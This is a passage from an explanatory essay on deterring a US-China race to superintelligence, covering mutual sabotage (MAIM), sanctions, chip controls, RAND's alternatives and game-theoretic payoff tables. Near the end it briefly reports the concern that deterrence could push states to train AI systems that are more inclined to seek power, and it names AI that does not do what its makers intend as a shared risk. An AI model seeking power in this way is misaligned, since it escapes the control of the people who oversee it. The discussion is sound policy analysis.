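Shared ownership could take two forms. If several allies owned a data center together, an attack on it would injure all of them and give each a reason to retaliate. This would protect the project, and it resembles NATO's multinational battle groups. If the United States and China owned one together, neither could sabotage it without damaging its own property, and each could watch the work from inside. Neither would have much reason to make a threat, so there would be no need for deterrence. Governments that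 trusted each other enough to agree to this would probably not need the tripwire.

Automatic sanctions are the only one of these devices that a forbidden run would itself set off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing an agreement on AI, and note that concrete proposals are scarce. They think enforcement might have to respond to fairly small violations. A law could impose penalties as soon as inspectors reported a violation or had to leave, unless the legislature voted to suspend them. A president would then have to act to back down. The penalties would harm the country imposing them far less than a war would, and it could lift them if the report proved false, so automatic sanctions would be much less dangerous than an automatic nuclear response.

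Unlike sabotage, sanctions have the weakness that they leave the target with its model. If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations, sanctions alone deter only if the target's losses from them would exceed 1.1 times what it hopes to gain. No plausible sanctions would be that severe if the prize were world dominance. Sanctions work better in support of sabotage. In the earlier example, a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage was not enough to deter. With automatic sanctions added, and the same 90 percent chance of detection, it becomes enough once the target's losses from sanctions reach about 28 percent of its expected gain.

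Cutting off a rival's chips would hurt it more than most penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply of the most advanced AI chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could cut it off for months or even years. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot use those restrictions as a threat. It could threaten to tighten them, or promise to relax them in return for inspections. Relaxing them would speed up China's research, which is presumably why Washington has been reluctant to offer it.

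### RAND's alternatives and the race as a game

Two of the RAND researchers who raised the original objection have since proposed strategies that involve no threats against AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

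Under Mazarr's own version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect itself by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of its AI infrastructure, and by preparing the rest of society for attacks that use AI. This directly conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who recommend that states leave their data centers exposed.

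Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He says nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM rests on preemption, but say the urge to strike first will exist with or without it.

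The choice between these positions depends mostly on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with years between a scientific discovery and a usable weapon. In that case a state that is somewhat behind can recover, and being behind does less harm if the state is resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion could carry a state far ahead of its rivals and that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, in which case resilience would not be enough. No such event has happened, so there is no precedent to judge by. Mazarr concedes that leaders will act on their perceptions, and that a single profound threshold could change his assessment.

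A gradual change also would not make hardening safe while the other side still relied on sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worried about this situation, in which protected data centers leave missiles as the only threat. Mazarr's promise not to attack would have to come first, and he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever its rival does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds weapons based on AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and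 the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

The result for repeated play is unexpected, since repetition often helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. Perhaps a breakthrough that ends the contest leaves too little time for punishment. Whatever the reason, Root's game gives MAIM little support. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, but in his equilibrium both states carry it out. As in any such model, the result depends on the payoffs chosen, and a government that valued growth differently might behave differently.

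Root finds some room for cooperation when he includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems or AI that does not do what its makers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with two sets of payoffs, which are numbers for what a state gets. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for a state | As advocates of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
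|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the advocates' view, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. On the other view, it does better by racing only if its rival races, because a state that wins the race still has to live with the dangers it has created. With these numbers, holding back is better if the state thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will hold back too.

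Here a shared risk restrains both states without either making a threat. The risk comes from the technology, so neither side has to create it on purpose or prove that it is willing to start a war. But both governments have to believe the risk is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare a deterrence regime to nuclear crises in which somebody had not received the message. A government that thought AI was safe would see the payoffs the advocates describe and race.

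They are undecided about whether threats would help. A few years of mutual deterrence might give researchers time to make AI safer and diplomats time to reach agreements. Deterrence might also encourage each state to train AI systems to prevail over its rival, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They expect either effect to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train models as advanced as today's best without huge data centers, and a government would then have much less to target.
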